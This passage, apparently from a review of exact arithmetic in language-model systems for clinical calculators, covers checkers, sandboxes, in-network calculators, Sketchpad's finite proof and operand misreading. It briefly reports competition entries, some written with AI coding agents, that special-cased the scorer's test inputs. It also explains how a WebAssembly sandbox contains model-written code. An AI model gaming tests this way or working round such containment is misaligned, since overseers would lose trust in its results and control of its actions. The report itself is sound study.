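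The program also has to use the right number format from the moment it reads its input. If the parser converts "1.4" to binary floating point before passing it to a rational library, the library does exact arithmetic on a slightly wrong number.

Rounding too early does more damage. The Cockcroft-Gault denominator for the patient is 100.8. A program that rounds it to 101 before dividing returns 25.19 instead of 25.24. The MedCalc-Bench audit found that a calculator for steroid doses also rounded an intermediate value.

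Overflow occurs when a result is too large for its format. A signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and on many systems adding one to that gives −2,147,483,648. Python's integers grow as needed, so they don't overflow. Floating-point numbers above roughly 1.8 × 10^308 become "infinity".

Some inputs have no meaningful result. A creatinine level of zero makes the Cockcroft-Gault formula divide by zero, for which standard floating-point arithmetic returns infinity. For zero divided by zero, it returns "not a number". Testing whether "not a number" is below 30 always gives false, so an alarm for poor kidney function would stay off. An age of 150 gives a negative clearance without an arithmetic fault. A calculator that refuses such inputs is fail-secure in the sense of Lampson and colleagues.

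The program also needs a rule for missing values. When Jin and colleagues had physicians review calculations from emergency department notes, two of the 16 calculators scored poorly because the system made wrong assumptions about values missing from the notes.

### Checking one answer instead of the whole program

A designer can avoid some of this trust by checking each answer as it arrives. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) shows why testing the program may not be enough. It examines the five highest-ranked entries from a competition to write fast QR factorisation programs for graphics processors. A QR factorisation splits a table of numbers into two simpler ones, which helps to solve systems of equations. At least one of the five entries came from a participant who was new to the subject and had used AI coding agents.

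All five entries had passed every accuracy test in the competition, but when Fountoulakis and colleagues ran them on 1,050 more cases from the organisers' own generator, each failed at least three. The winner, which was 107 times as fast as the standard routine, failed 155, while the standard routine failed none. Four of the five entries contained special code for kinds of input that the generator produced at the sizes used for scoring, which partly explains why they did so well.

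The competition's checker caught these failures by measuring how well the two returned tables satisfied the definition of a QR factorisation. It used no information about how the programs worked. Running the same checker on every output in daily use would also have caught all of them.

Fountoulakis and colleagues want to develop formally justified checks of this kind that certify a particular answer without a correctness proof for the program behind it. Their example is a system of linear equations, Ax = b, where A holds the coefficients, b the right-hand sides and x the unknowns. Let x̂ be a proposed solution. The checker puts x̂ into the equations and computes the residual b − Ax̂, the amount by which they fail to balance. In its simplest form, the bound is

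relative error of x̂ ≤ cond(A) × ‖b − Ax̂‖ / ‖b‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, and cond(A), the condition number, measures how strongly small changes in the data can affect the solution. A more general version includes an extra matrix that can make the bound tighter.

Suppose a program solves 2x + y = 5 and x + 3y = 10 and returns x = 1.01 and y = 2.99. Substituting these values gives 5.01 and 9.98, so the residual is (−0.01, 0.02), and its length is 0.2% of the length of the right-hand side, (5, 10). The condition number of the coefficient matrix is about 2.62, so the relative error is at most 0.53%, whatever method the program used. The true solution is x = 1 and y = 3, and the actual error is 0.45%.

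With such a check, the checker can replace the solver in the trusted computing base. What must be trusted then includes the checker's upper limit for the condition number and its own rounding, which the bound has to account for. This is worthwhile when checking is much simpler than solving, as it often is for large systems of equations.

A separate checker adds little when the calculation is a creatinine clearance. It could confirm the last division by multiplying back, since 25.24 × 100.8 is 2,544.192, which is close enough to 2,544 to show that 25.24 is correct to two decimals. But a checker for the complete formula would be about as long as the calculator itself. It also couldn't detect a wrong formula or a misread creatinine level, because it would test the answer only against the equation it receives.

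### The runtime and the sandbox

Code written by a model can do more than calculate. It might delete files or send patient data to a server, so developers run the interpreter that executes it in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. A plain calculator runs no code from the model, so it does not need a sandbox.

*Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) describes a sandbox and is unusually explicit about what the sandbox relies on. Each program in the sandbox carries out a single step in a larger AI workflow, and the sandbox guarantees that none of them can produce an outside effect on its own. Searching a program's code for forbidden calls is not enough, because a program can assemble the name of a networking function from text fragments while it runs. No algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will do something like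 this.

McCann therefore removes the ability altogether. Developers compile each program to WebAssembly, a code format in which a program can call only the outside functions that its host provides. The host provides only functions from an approved list, the whitelist. These process data or write down a request for an effect, which separate software then examines and carries out. The guarantee depends on five components:

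1. The WebAssembly runtime must isolate programs and give them no undeclared abilities.
2. The host functions must be free of side effects, and must always return the same output for the same input.
3. The whitelist must contain only such functions.
4. The verification gate must check each program's signature, its fingerprint and the functions it calls, and there must be no other way to start a program.
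5. The directive interpreter, which carries out the requested effects, must first apply the system's rules to them.

The programs are outside this base. McCann's system has about 37 programs, with about 17,000 lines of code, and users may add more. The proofs are on paper, and no proof assistant has checked them.

The sandbox also makes calculations easier to reproduce, since a program that can't read a clock, a file or a network connection can use only its declared inputs. But the sandbox limits a program's effects and doesn't check whether the answer is correct, so the faulty clearance line would pass the gate and return 49.47 every time.

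Even the modest guarantee that the returned number is what the written program computes requires a different trusted base, one that includes the compiler. McCann can leave the compiler out because the gate inspects the compiled program for forbidden functions, but a compiler fault could change a multiplication without adding a forbidden function. The processor and the operating system must also be trusted, since either could alter a result that the program had computed correctly.

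## Exact calculation inside the network

A tool call runs the calculation outside the model and returns the result as text. Some researchers have instead put the exact calculation inside the model's forward pass, the single run through the network's layers that produces the scores for the next token. Between layers, the network holds a long list of numbers for each token, called activations or hidden states, and a calculator can take its instructions directly from them. The model then writes no code, so the system needs no sandbox, and it uses no tokens on the call.

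### Attaching a calculator to hidden states

*OccamLLM* (Dugan, Jiménez-Benetó and colleagues, 2024) attaches a calculator to Llama 3 without changing Llama's weights. At each token, a small trained network reads the hidden states and chooses the calculator's operation, such as addition or a square root. Another trained network, the switch, outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.5, the system adds the calculator's result to the text, and Llama continues from there. Otherwise, the system adds Llama's own next token.

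The hidden states determine only which operation to perform. The operands come from a string parser, ordinary code that picks out the most recent numbers in the text. To multiply 72 by 1.4 for the 87-year-old patient, Llama would probably have to write out both numbers first so that they were the most recent. If it miscopied one, the calculation would use the wrong number.

Dugan and colleagues report 100% accuracy on single operations, more than double the score of GPT-4o. GPT-4o with a code interpreter came close, but it needed over 50 times as many tokens on average. The operations included sines, logarithms and square roots. Most of these values have endless decimal expansions, so an answer can only be correct to some number of digits. The comparison with GPT-4o is outdated, since the best current models are much better at arithmetic.

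Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, went further and took the operands from the activations too. Their Integrated Gated Calculator is a module with 17 million weights, which they inserted after layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B. It works as follows:

1. The module waits for the point where the user's message ends, because only then is the whole problem in the text.
2. A trained part searches the activations of the earlier tokens for the two numbers and the operator. For each digit position it gives a probability to each of eleven options, the ten digits and a marker for the end of the number.
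3. The calculator takes the most probable options, turns them into whole numbers and carries out the operation on the graphics processor.
4. Another trained part adds the digits of the result to the activations of the tokens that follow. Learned gates control how strongly, and the model writes the answer as ordinary text.

Errors can't flow back through the calculator during training, because it works with definite digits and not with quantities that training can nudge up or down. Dietz and Klakow therefore trained the reading part separately, by showing it the correct operands and operator for each example. They tested the module on BIG-bench Arithmetic, a set of short questions with numbers of up to five digits, and compared it with the same Llama model after ordinary training on the same data with the same number of extra weights:

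| Operation | Without calculator | With calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 99% |
| Subtraction | 88% | 99% |
| Multiplication | 22% | 99% |
| Division | 75% | 98% |

The gain in multiplication is very large, but the system still gets one or two answers in a hundred wrong. If the calculator works, those errors come from the trained parts that read the operands and write the answer. So an exact calculator did not guarantee correct answers, even on questions as simple as "What is 42 divided by 6?", with no other text to confuse the reading.

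Because of the way the module stores numbers, some misreadings cause large errors. Llama 3.1 splits a long number into groups of three digits starting from the left, so the module stores the leading digit first and needs the end marker to determine the number's size. If it places the marker one position late, 48 becomes a number in the four hundreds. The eleven options also don't include a decimal point, so the module as described could not read a creatinine level of 1.4. Numbers also have a fixed maximum length, which is ten digits in this version.

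Other work also suggests that numbers are hard to read from activations. *Arithmetic Without Numbers*, a draft about taking tool arguments from a model's activations, found internal states that behave like values, but the readings were brittle and depended on the wording of the prompt. A written tool call can also be wrong, but ordinary software can inspect it before the calculation runs. A designer using the Integrated Gated Calculator could recover some of this advantage by recording the digits the module decodes, since it represents them explicitly.

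### How Sketchpad calculates

In both of those designs, conventional arithmetic produces the result and the network only supplies the instructions. In Sketchpad, the network produces every digit itself. Sketchpad is built on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that can also read images, to which Mohsenvand added an adapter with about 10 million trained weights.

All the working is on a sheet, a grid of cells that each hold a digit or nothing. Ordinary software, the runtime, writes the problem on the sheet and shows the model three cells at a time as a small picture. The prompt contains this view, a token for the current operation and a few fixed placeholders, but no earlier steps and no other part of the sheet. In one forward pass the model outputs the result for those three cells. The runtime writes it on the sheet, and the view moves on.

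In an addition such as 958 + 167, the three cells of a view hold one column, with the carry at the top and the two digits below it. The model outputs the column's sum as a single token between 0 and 19, or a token that means stop.

| Pass | Carry | Upper digit | Lower digit | Model's output | Written on the sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | 8 | 7 | 15 | 5, carry 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 2, carry 1 |
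| 3 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 11 | 1, carry 1 |
| 4 | 1 | blank | blank | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | blank | blank | blank | stop | nothing |

The written digits, read from left to right, give 1,125. Adding two 1,000-digit numbers works the same way and takes about 1,000 passes. Each pass takes roughly a tenth of a second on a laptop, so the sum takes about 100 seconds if the program does nothing else at the same time.

Each view in addition has a carry, which is either blank or 1, and two digit cells with eleven possible contents each, so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible views. Long multiplication has 1,553, subtraction has 242, and the two extra operations that division needs have 409 between them, for a total of 2,446. Mohsenvand listed all of them with their correct outputs and trained the adapter on the list. The model got 12 of them right before training.

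In division, for example, the model computes the digits and the borrows, while the runtime follows a fixed outer loop and decides where on the sheet each step takes place. To divide 4,100 by 59, the runtime first reaches 410, and the model has to work out how many times 59 goes into it. The model uses only the leading digits, 41 and 5, and estimates 8. Subtracting 8 × 59 = 472 from 410 leaves a borrow in the last column, so the estimate is too high. The model lowers it to 7 and adds 59 back, but the result is still negative. It lowers the estimate to 6 and adds 59 again, which gives a remainder of 56. The runtime then brings down the last zero to make 560, and the next digit is 9, so the answer is 69 with a remainder of 29. A theorem in Donald Knuth's textbook on computer arithmetic guarantees that such an estimate is never too low and at most 2 too high if the divisor's first digit is 5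 or more. For other divisors, the procedure first multiplies both numbers by a suitable factor.

### Why a finite check covers every length

Mohsenvand proves that a model which handles each view correctly will also handle every calculation correctly, however long. Write f(v) for the model's output on a view v, and T(v) for the correct output in the table. If c_t is the state of the sheet and the runtime after t steps, then

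c_(t+1) = paint(c_t, f(view(c_t))),

where view(c_t) is the view that the runtime shows and paint writes the output on the sheet. A reference run follows the same rule with T in place of f. According to the theorem, the model's run matches the reference run at every step, from every permitted starting sheet, if and only if f(v) = T(v) for every view that the reference runs reach.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Both runs start from the same sheet. If the sheets are the same after t steps, the runtime shows the model the same view in both runs, the model gives the output in the table, and the next sheets are also the same. Conversely, if different outputs always leave different sheets, a wrong output on any view that a reference run reaches would make the two runs differ at that point.

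If the runtime shows only views from the table, checking the 2,446 views is enough for problems of any length, because longer problems repeat the same views in a different order. Nine sums of 4 to 1,024 digits together used 202 of the 242 addition views.

The argument fails when a step can also read the steps before it, as in chain of thought, because every step then has a context that the model has never seen in exactly that form. Mohsenvand makes this precise with an artificial network that only has to keep repeating the state u. A lookup gives u a lead of R over its rival v. But the network also has an attention head, a component that averages over everything written so far, and at step i this head adds

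4R(i + 2) / (e^c + 2i + 6)

to the score of v. The constant c is part of the network's design. The added amount creeps up towards 2R, so sooner or later it exceeds R and the network writes v. A larger c delays the failure. If testers try contexts of up to 100 tokens, the construction sets e^c to 305. The network then passes all of their tests and first fails at step 152. For any finite set of tests, there is a network of this kind that passes them all and fails later.

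This shows that passing a finite number of tests can't rule out such a fault for networks in general, not that any real model has one. Other evidence could rule it out. For example, a proof that earlier text can never move a score by as much as half of the correct token's lead would restore the guarantee for every length. Real models have a limited context window, so the number of possible contexts is finite, but it is still far too large to test them all. The vocabulary of Sketchpad's model has 248,320 tokens, which already gives about 10^108 different contexts of 20 tokens.

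### Margins on a real device

The proofs treat the model's scores (logits) as exact numbers, but rounding on a real processor can shift them slightly. A check that recorded only right or wrong would miss a view where the correct token's score is barely the highest. Mohsenvand therefore measured the margin, the correct token's score minus the highest score of any other token. For a view with several outputs, the margin is the smallest of these differences.

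Suppose rounding changes each score by at most τ. The correct token's score can fall by at most τ and the next-highest score can rise by at most τ, so the margin between them shrinks by at most 2τ. If the margin is greater than 2τ before rounding, the correct token still has the highest score afterward.

All 2,446 views passed in a check that took 3.5 minutes with the model running in a web browser on an Apple M4 laptop. The smallest margin was 3.02 logits, for 5 + 6 with no carry, so changes to the logits of less than half that (1.51) each would not alter any output.

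The measurement used one view at a time, but in normal use the program can process up to 32 together, which changes the scores slightly. In a further test, Mohsenvand put every view into random batches of 2, 4 and 32, and no score moved by more than 1.09, which is below the limit. But the test covered only a sample of the possible batches, including 1,223 of about three million possible pairs. A harmful batch seems unlikely, because the smallest margin would have to fall by 3.02 and no margin changed by more than 0.64, but the test doesn't rule one out. For batched calculations, the guarantee therefore still depends partly on the kind of measurement that the theorem was meant to replace. Running one view at a time avoids this but is slower.

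The guarantee also applies only to a particular set of files on a particular device. When Mohsenvand compressed an earlier version of the model to 4-bit numbers, some margins fell from +9.4 to −8.9, turning clear successes into clear failures. A program that loads the current model compares the files' fingerprints with those in the certificate, so it would reject such a version. On a different graphics processor, the program repeats the check only for the tenth of the views with the smallest margins, unless the user asks for all of them. Extending the guarantee to a new device strictly requires the full check, which takes about 3.5 minutes.

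### The check of 1,857 rules

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, used a finite check in the same way, but for computation in general. They worked with a Lag system, a simple machine that rewrites a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two symbols, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, and deletes the first. If the rule for "ab" adds "c", for example, the string "abd" becomes "bdc". Their system has 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, and it can simulate a universal Turing machine, so with enough time and memory it can run any algorithm.

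The model was Llama 4, with no extra training. At each step it received a fixed prompt containing all the rules, followed by the two current symbols. An automated search revised the prompt, using the rules the model had got wrong, until Llama 4 applied all 1,857 correctly. Since each step depends only on the prompt and two symbols, the same kind of step-by-step proof extends this result to strings of any length.

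This is more general than Sketchpad, but the evidence for each step is weaker. Lewandowski and colleagues set the temperature to zero, fixed the random seeds and checked whether the output matched the rule, but they did not measure how much more probable each chosen symbol was than the next most likely one. If the gap was small, the model could choose a different symbol on other hardware or on a server that processes several requests together, and a single wrong symbol can ruin everything after it. The result also shows what a language model can do in principle, since imitating a Turing machine one symbol at a time is an impractical way to compute something like a creatinine clearance.

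They had obtained the same result earlier for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google has since withdrawn that model, so outsiders can no longer verify the claim. They therefore repeated the work with Llama 4, whose weights anyone can download. A hospital that relied on a check of a hosted model would face the same problem whenever the provider replaced the model.

In another experiment, Lewandowski and colleagues made networks with random, untrained weights follow all 1,857 rules. They trained a separate encoder and decoder to translate the symbols into a form in which the network gave the right responses. A guarantee for that system would depend on the encoder and decoder as much as on the network.

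### What the design adds to the trusted computing base

An ordinary calculator already does exact integer arithmetic, and Sketchpad clearly does not reduce the trusted computing base by moving that work into a network. It removes only the code that adds, subtracts and multiplies single digits, which is tiny and has been tested by processor makers for decades. It adds the model's weights, the pictures of the digits, the software that runs the model in the browser, and the program that measures the margins. The processor and the operating system stay in the base.

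The table of correct outputs is also part of the trusted computing base. If the row for 7 + 8 gave 16, training would teach the model to answer 16, and that answer would pass the check with an ample margin.

The trusted computing base also includes the runtime, which is a few hundred lines of conventional code for each procedure. It lays out the problem, chooses the views, copies digits and writes the outputs. Suppose a bug places 167 one column too far to the left in the addition above. The model then adds 958 and 1,670 and returns 2,628. Each view is in the table and each output is correct for its view, so neither the certificate nor the runtime's test for unknown views would reveal the mistake.

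Mohsenvand acknowledges that the Lean proofs cover an abstract machine and assume that the runtime's procedures produce only views from the table and compute the intended functions. Lean has not verified either assumption for the actual layouts. The evidence for them is the textbook theory behind the procedures, tests on 1,000 random problems per procedure, and a check during every calculation that each view is in the table. This is decent evidence for short programs that do schoolbook arithmetic, but it is the same kind of evidence that supports an ordinary calculator.

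The gate that controls the arithmetic adapter also has to work. Mohsenvand added it because arithmetic training can damage a model's other abilities, and an early adapter lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions by 16.4 points. The gate multiplies the adapter's contribution by a number g, which the runtime sets. With g = 1, the model does the arithmetic. With g = 0, its outputs were identical to the original model's, bit for bit, in every test. If the runtime left g at 0 during a calculation, the digits would come from the untrained model, which gets almost all of the views wrong. The Integrated Gated Calculator has gates for a similar purpose, but they are learned, so no one can list the cases in which they open correctly.

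For someone who only wants the right clearance, a few lines of Python are the better choice because they depend on fewer parts. Tool use is exact but moves the calculation outside the network, and Mohsenvand built Sketchpad to find out whether a network can be exact itself. When Mohsenvand altered the network's internal state after layer 20 of 24 to resemble the state for a different answer, the output changed to that answer in 79 of 80 addition steps and all 80 multiplication steps, which is good evidence that the network determines the digits.

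A neural network can be part of the trusted computing base with real assurance, as in Sketchpad. Reading its roughly 880 million weights won't explain how the network works, but anyone with the files can test it on every input the arithmetic procedures will ever give it. This is possible because the runtime divides each problem into pieces so small that a table can list them all.

No method described so far can divide up the reading of operands in this way. The patient's creatinine might appear in a table, in the middle of a sentence or next to last month's value, and nobody can list every note that a doctor might write. Sketchpad's arithmetic starts only after someone or something has put the numbers on the sheet.

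## How operands are misread

In a system that works from a patient's note, the language model has to put the numbers on Sketchpad's sheet or into a calculator's input fields.

### The five parts of reading an operand

To read an operand, the model must locate the passage relevant to the parameter, select the right value if the note contains several, copy the digits, convert the value to the unit the program expects, and assign it to the right parameter.

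Many medical scores also take yes-or-no answers and categories as inputs. Locating these can require medical knowledge, because the only sign of a condition in a note may be a drug the patient takes. Conversion then means translating the doctor's wording into one of the labels the calculator accepts.

The table shows one failure of each kind for the 87-year-old patient, whose correct clearance is 25.24 mL/min. All the misreadings are invented.

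| Part that fails | What the model does | Input to the calculator | Clearance (mL/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | Overlooks the weight and fills in the ideal weight | 59.6 kg | 31.34 |
| Selecting | Takes an earlier creatinine level from the same note | 1.1 mg/dL | 32.12 |
| Copying | Swaps the digits of the age | 78 years | 29.52 |
| Converting | Finds creatinine reported as 124 µmol/L and passes the number on as mg/dL | 124 mg/dL | 0.285 |
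| Assigning | Swaps age and weight | 48 years, 87 kg | 64.40 |

In the last row, the calculator's inputs describe a 48-year-old man who weighs 87 kg. Because this is more than his ideal weight, the calculator uses an adjusted weight of 70.56 kg, which is the ideal weight plus 40% of the excess. As in the other rows, its arithmetic is correct for the inputs it received.

Some of the smaller errors in the table are probably more dangerous than the largest one. Suppose the hospital's software raises an alarm when a clearance falls below 30. The unit error makes the creatinine level almost 90 times too high, but the alarm still goes off, and a doctor would hardly believe a clearance of 0.285. The overlooked weight, the earlier creatinine level and the swapped fields all produce plausible numbers above 30, so the alarm doesn't go off for a patient whose true clearance is below 30.

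(A correct conversion doesn't restore 25.24 exactly either. One mg/dL of creatinine is 88.4 µmol/L, so 124 µmol/L is 1.403 mg/dL, and the clearance comes out as 25.19. The laboratory's rounding accounts for the difference.)

A wrong input doesn't always show which part failed. A creatinine level of 1.1 could be an earlier result or a miscopied 1.4, and only someone who looks at the note can tell which. Most published error counts record that a value was wrong but not why.

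### Misreadings in patient notes

Zhong and colleagues give the clearest count of misread operands. Their system pairs programs from GPT-5.5 with a specially trained version of Qwen3-8B. They tested it on 1,100 patient notes, 20 for each of 55 calculators, and it got 146 answers wrong. In 80 of these, at least one input differed from the reference annotation, which they call an extraction error. In the other 66, all inputs matched, and they attributed the error to the generated program. So about 7.3% of the notes led to a wrong answer involving a misread operand.

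Extraction errors dominated in four scores that depend on clinical judgement: Wells PE, for blood clots in the lungs; FeverPAIN, for sore throats; the Charlson comorbidity index; and the HEART score, for chest pain. Program errors dominated in the steroid converter and in the gestational age calculator, where the problems were with dates and the format of the answer.

A model can overlook an operand that has no number, as happened in one HEART case. The patient had diabetes and high blood pressure and took atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. The model failed to infer high cholesterol from the drug and entered "false" for that condition. The score gives two points for three or more risk factors but one for two, so the program returned a total of 4 instead of 5.

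The split of 80 extraction errors to 66 program errors may understate misreading. When Zhong and colleagues gave the same programs the reference inputs, accuracy was 94.91%, with 56 answers still wrong. The programs are deterministic, so all 66 supposed program errors should have remained if the extracted inputs had been identical to the reference, but at least ten disappeared. Perhaps the matching rule ignored differences in how the model wrote a date or a unit, and those differences changed the programs' results.

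*MedCalc-Pro* contains a larger table of errors for a system built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its 2,268 cases fall into three groups. In the first, the question names the one calculator to use. In the second, the system must work out which calculators fit a clinical question. In the third, one calculator takes the result of another as input.

| Error | Single calculator (1,048 cases) | Several calculators (1,158 cases) | Nested calculators (62 cases) |
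|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 468 | 116 | 27 |
| Wrong category | 386 | 66 | 23 |
| Wrong unit conversion | 75 | 55 | 0 |
| Missing, wrong or superfluous calculator | 7 | 883 | 12 |

When the question named the calculator, 929 of 936 errors (99%) concerned operands. When the question didn't name it, the share was 21%, mainly because the system so often chose the wrong calculator. Unit conversion accounted for about a ninth of all operand errors. Wrong categories were several times as common as unit conversion errors, which is consistent with the study by Zhong and colleagues.

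These counts should be treated with some caution. The accompanying text describes a manual examination of 50 cases, but the table adds up to 2,118 errors, so that examination can't be the source of all of them. The standard for a correct extraction also seems strict. In the single-calculator group, the system extracted the inputs correctly 53.56% of the time but got 80.15% of the scores right, so in at least a quarter of the cases the score was right even though the inputs were marked wrong.

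Benchmarks that grade only the final answer miss some misreadings. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) note that MedCalc-Bench accepts any number within 5% of the reference. For the 87-year-old patient, a model could enter any age from 85 to 89 and still get full marks. They regraded 940 cases with a much narrower tolerance and required the formula, extracted values, arithmetic and answer all to be right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. The drop reflects all four requirements, so it doesn't measure misreading alone.

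They also list typical errors, such as using yesterday's creatinine level and treating a value in µmol/L as mg/dL, which are two of the invented failures above. A language model did the grading. On a sample of 46 questions, it agreed with experts more closely than any pair of human annotators agreed with each other, except in judging extraction, so it apparently also has difficulty deciding whether a model has read a note correctly.

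### Is miscopying rare?

Studies of patient notes suggest that language models have more trouble choosing and interpreting values than copying them, but none of those studies counted copying errors separately.

School word problems come closer to isolating the copying, because the text is short and usually contains few competing values. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) took 100 GSM8K problems with one- or two-digit numbers and made 50 versions of each problem for each of six ranges, replacing the original numbers with random ones of up to ten million. They tested nine models, most of them small, with GPT-4o the strongest. They then sampled 100 responses per model for each of the three highest ranges and looked for miscopied numbers, such as 13,337,042 for 1,337,042.

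| Size of the numbers | Responses with a miscopied number (of 900) | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0 | none |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B (2) |
| 1 to 10 million | 7 | Qwen 2.5 7B (4); Llama 3.2 3B, Mathstral 7B and Phi 3 Mini (1 each) |

GPT-4o made no copying errors in its 300 responses. That is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1%, so this result alone doesn't show that copying is safe enough for a clinic.

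Shrestha and colleagues did not sample the shorter numbers for copying errors, and every number in the creatinine example is short. Another part of their study does limit how common those errors could be, though. Whenever a model got a wrong answer, GPT-4o rewrote its solution as a Python program and corrected any miscopied numbers. If the program then produced the right answer, the researchers concluded that the reasoning had been sound and that the model had made an arithmetic or copying error. With numbers of one or two digits, such errors occurred in 0.1% of GPT-4o's 5,000 answers and 0.4% of Qwen 2.5 7B's. Copying errors can't have been more common than that, not counting answers whose reasoning was also wrong.

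Mistral 7B, an older model, reached 9.3% on the same measure. Most of that was probably due to bad arithmetic, since the model didn't miscopy any of the much longer numbers in its 300 sampled responses.

The comparison with patient notes supports the claim that copying is the smaller problem. Copying and arithmetic errors together affected 0.4% of the answers with short numbers from Qwen 2.5 7B, an older relative of Qwen3-8B of about the same size. Extraction errors made 7.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers from notes wrong. Zhong and colleagues found that calculators using laboratory values and body measurements did best, although they have the most digits to copy and should have done worst if miscopied digits were the main problem in notes.

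The claim rests on comparing different studies that used different texts. A direct test would count all five kinds of failure on the same notes. The 611 "wrong values" in the *MedCalc-Pro* table could be any mixture of overlooked, wrongly selected and miscopied numbers. Copying also gets harder as numbers get longer. Present evidence suggests that a model is unlikely to swap the digits of an age, but a designer shouldn't assume the same for a ten-digit account number.

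### Reading in other languages

A model may read less reliably in a language that was less common in its training data. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues tested this in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) with 100 word problems in 15 languages and 20 versions of each problem per language. Native speakers checked the translations. The models were open-weight and had up to about 70 billion parameters.

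Each problem came with a worked solution. Enevoldsen and colleagues counted how many of the solution's input numbers appeared anywhere in the model's response, then how many of its intermediate results appeared, and finally checked whether the model's answer was correct. They estimated how language affected the odds of success at each stage, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure.

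A language with about seven times as many web pages as another had roughly 1.4 times the odds of the operands being read correctly and 2.1 times the odds of a correct final answer. A model 3.6 times as large had about 1.6 times the odds of reading the operands correctly and 6.6 times the odds of a correct final answer. So an unfamiliar language interferes with reading the operands, but the gap between languages widens in the later steps. A larger model also improved the final answers much more than the reading.

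The first stage is only a rough measure of reading. A model that writes down both creatinine levels and then uses the wrong one would still get credit for the right one. An operand can also be the result of an earlier step, such as the 53 that the Cockcroft-Gault calculation multiplies by 48, so an arithmetic error can look like a failure to read. The estimates also compare languages and models with each other and don't give the percentage of operands that a model misreads.

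### Arguments taken from speech

If a doctor dictates the patient's values instead of typing them, there are no digits to copy. The model, or a speech recogniser that feeds it, has to work out the numbers from sound.

In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) converted each of 313 written requests into speech with six synthetic voices, producing 1,878 recordings. Each request required a tool call, with arguments that could be numbers, names or other text. They counted how often a wrong argument value was the reason a model made exactly the right call from the written request but not from the recording.

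| Model | Right from text, wrong from speech | Share due to a wrong value | Number of wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 229 | 57.2% | 131 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 254 | 54.3% | 138 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 329 | 39.5% | 130 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that the three models got almost the same number of values wrong, about 7% of the recordings each. Wrong values make up a smaller share of Qwen3-Omni's failures only because it made more mistakes of other kinds. The true rate of wrong values must be higher than 7%, since the count leaves out calls that were already wrong with written input. A few failures may also come from the synthetic voices, because two experts judged 97.7% of the clean recordings they checked to be faithful to the text.

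Vague wording hurt performance more than speech did. When Laskar and colleagues made the requests ambiguous and tested them in writing, Qwen3-Omni's score fell by 24.6 points, compared with 1.8 points for the change from clear text to speech. These scores cover the whole call, including the choice of tool, and a vague request may no longer contain the value. Still, the difference fits the evidence from patient notes that interpretation causes more trouble than transcription.

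Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B correct transcripts of 594 spoken requests, 540 of which required a tool call. The model chose the right tool for 493 of these, but 52 of the 493 calls (10.5%) had a wrong, missing or badly formed argument. With transcripts from three real speech recognisers, the share rose to between 14.9% and 16.7%. Most of this small model's argument errors were therefore not caused by speech recognition.

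They also changed a single word in the transcripts of 210 requests. Replacing a number, such as changing a temperature setting from "22" to "32", lowered the share of correct calls by 21.9 percentage points. Replacing a word such as "the" with "a" lowered it by 2.9 points. Across all seven kinds of edit, 216 calls went from right to wrong, 103 of them because of a wrong argument value.

Changing a number turned surprisingly few calls from right to wrong, 51 of 210. If the model was right about as often on these requests as on the full set, roughly 70% of its correct calls stayed correct, even though a model given "32" has no obvious way to recover the 22 that the speaker said. The result is good evidence that a wrong number does more harm than a wrong article, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret.

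### How small rates add up

The patient's note contains four numbers that the calculator needs: age, height, weight and creatinine. Suppose the model misreads each with a probability of 0.5%, an invented figure, and that the errors are independent. The probability of at least one misreading is

1 − 0.995^4 = 1.985%,

or about 2%. A score with 20 inputs would have at least one wrong in 9.5% of cases.

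As with other faults, misreadings of different operands are probably not independent. A model that takes its values from the record of an earlier visit will probably get both the weight and the creatinine level wrong. If all four misreadings always occur in the same notes, only 0.5% of notes are affected. At this error rate, the share of notes with at least one of the four operands misread is between 0.5% and 2%.

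Data from Zhong and colleagues illustrate the difference. Their 55 calculators have 328 required inputs. With 20 notes per calculator, the model had to read 6,560 values. It matched 97.47% of them, so it misread about 166. If these errors were independent, up to 14% of the 1,100 notes, or about 156, would contain at least one. Only 80 notes had both a misread input and a wrong answer, probably both because the misreadings clustered in a few difficult notes and because many of them didn't change the result. In the HEART score, for example, missing one of a patient's five risk factors doesn't change the score, because three are enough for the full two points.

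Results grouped by number of inputs point the same way:

| Inputs required | Calculations | All inputs correct | Score correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 2,750 | 65.22% | 68.91% |
| 4 to 7 | 817 | 47.52% | 53.98% |
| More than 7 | 299 | 36.32% | 42.81% |

The figures in the table come from *MedCalc-Pro*. Accuracy falls as the number of inputs grows, but more slowly than it would if errors were independent and equally likely for every input. Under that assumption, the 65.22% accuracy for calculators with up to three inputs implies that the model reads each input correctly at most 86.7% of the time. At that rate, it would read eight or more inputs correctly in at most 32% of cases, compared with the observed 36.32%. The inputs of large scores may be individually easier, since many are yes-or-no questions. Some failures in all three groups may have occurred because the system never selected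 the calculator, so the table is better evidence for the trend than for the exact rates.

A designer therefore needs to measure the share of notes in which every operand is right. Multiplying the accuracy rate for single operands only estimates this share. A high average can also hide the errors that matter. Zhong and colleagues also tried GLM-4 as the reader, and it matched a large share of the individual inputs, but this didn't lead to better final answers.

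### What nobody in these studies measured

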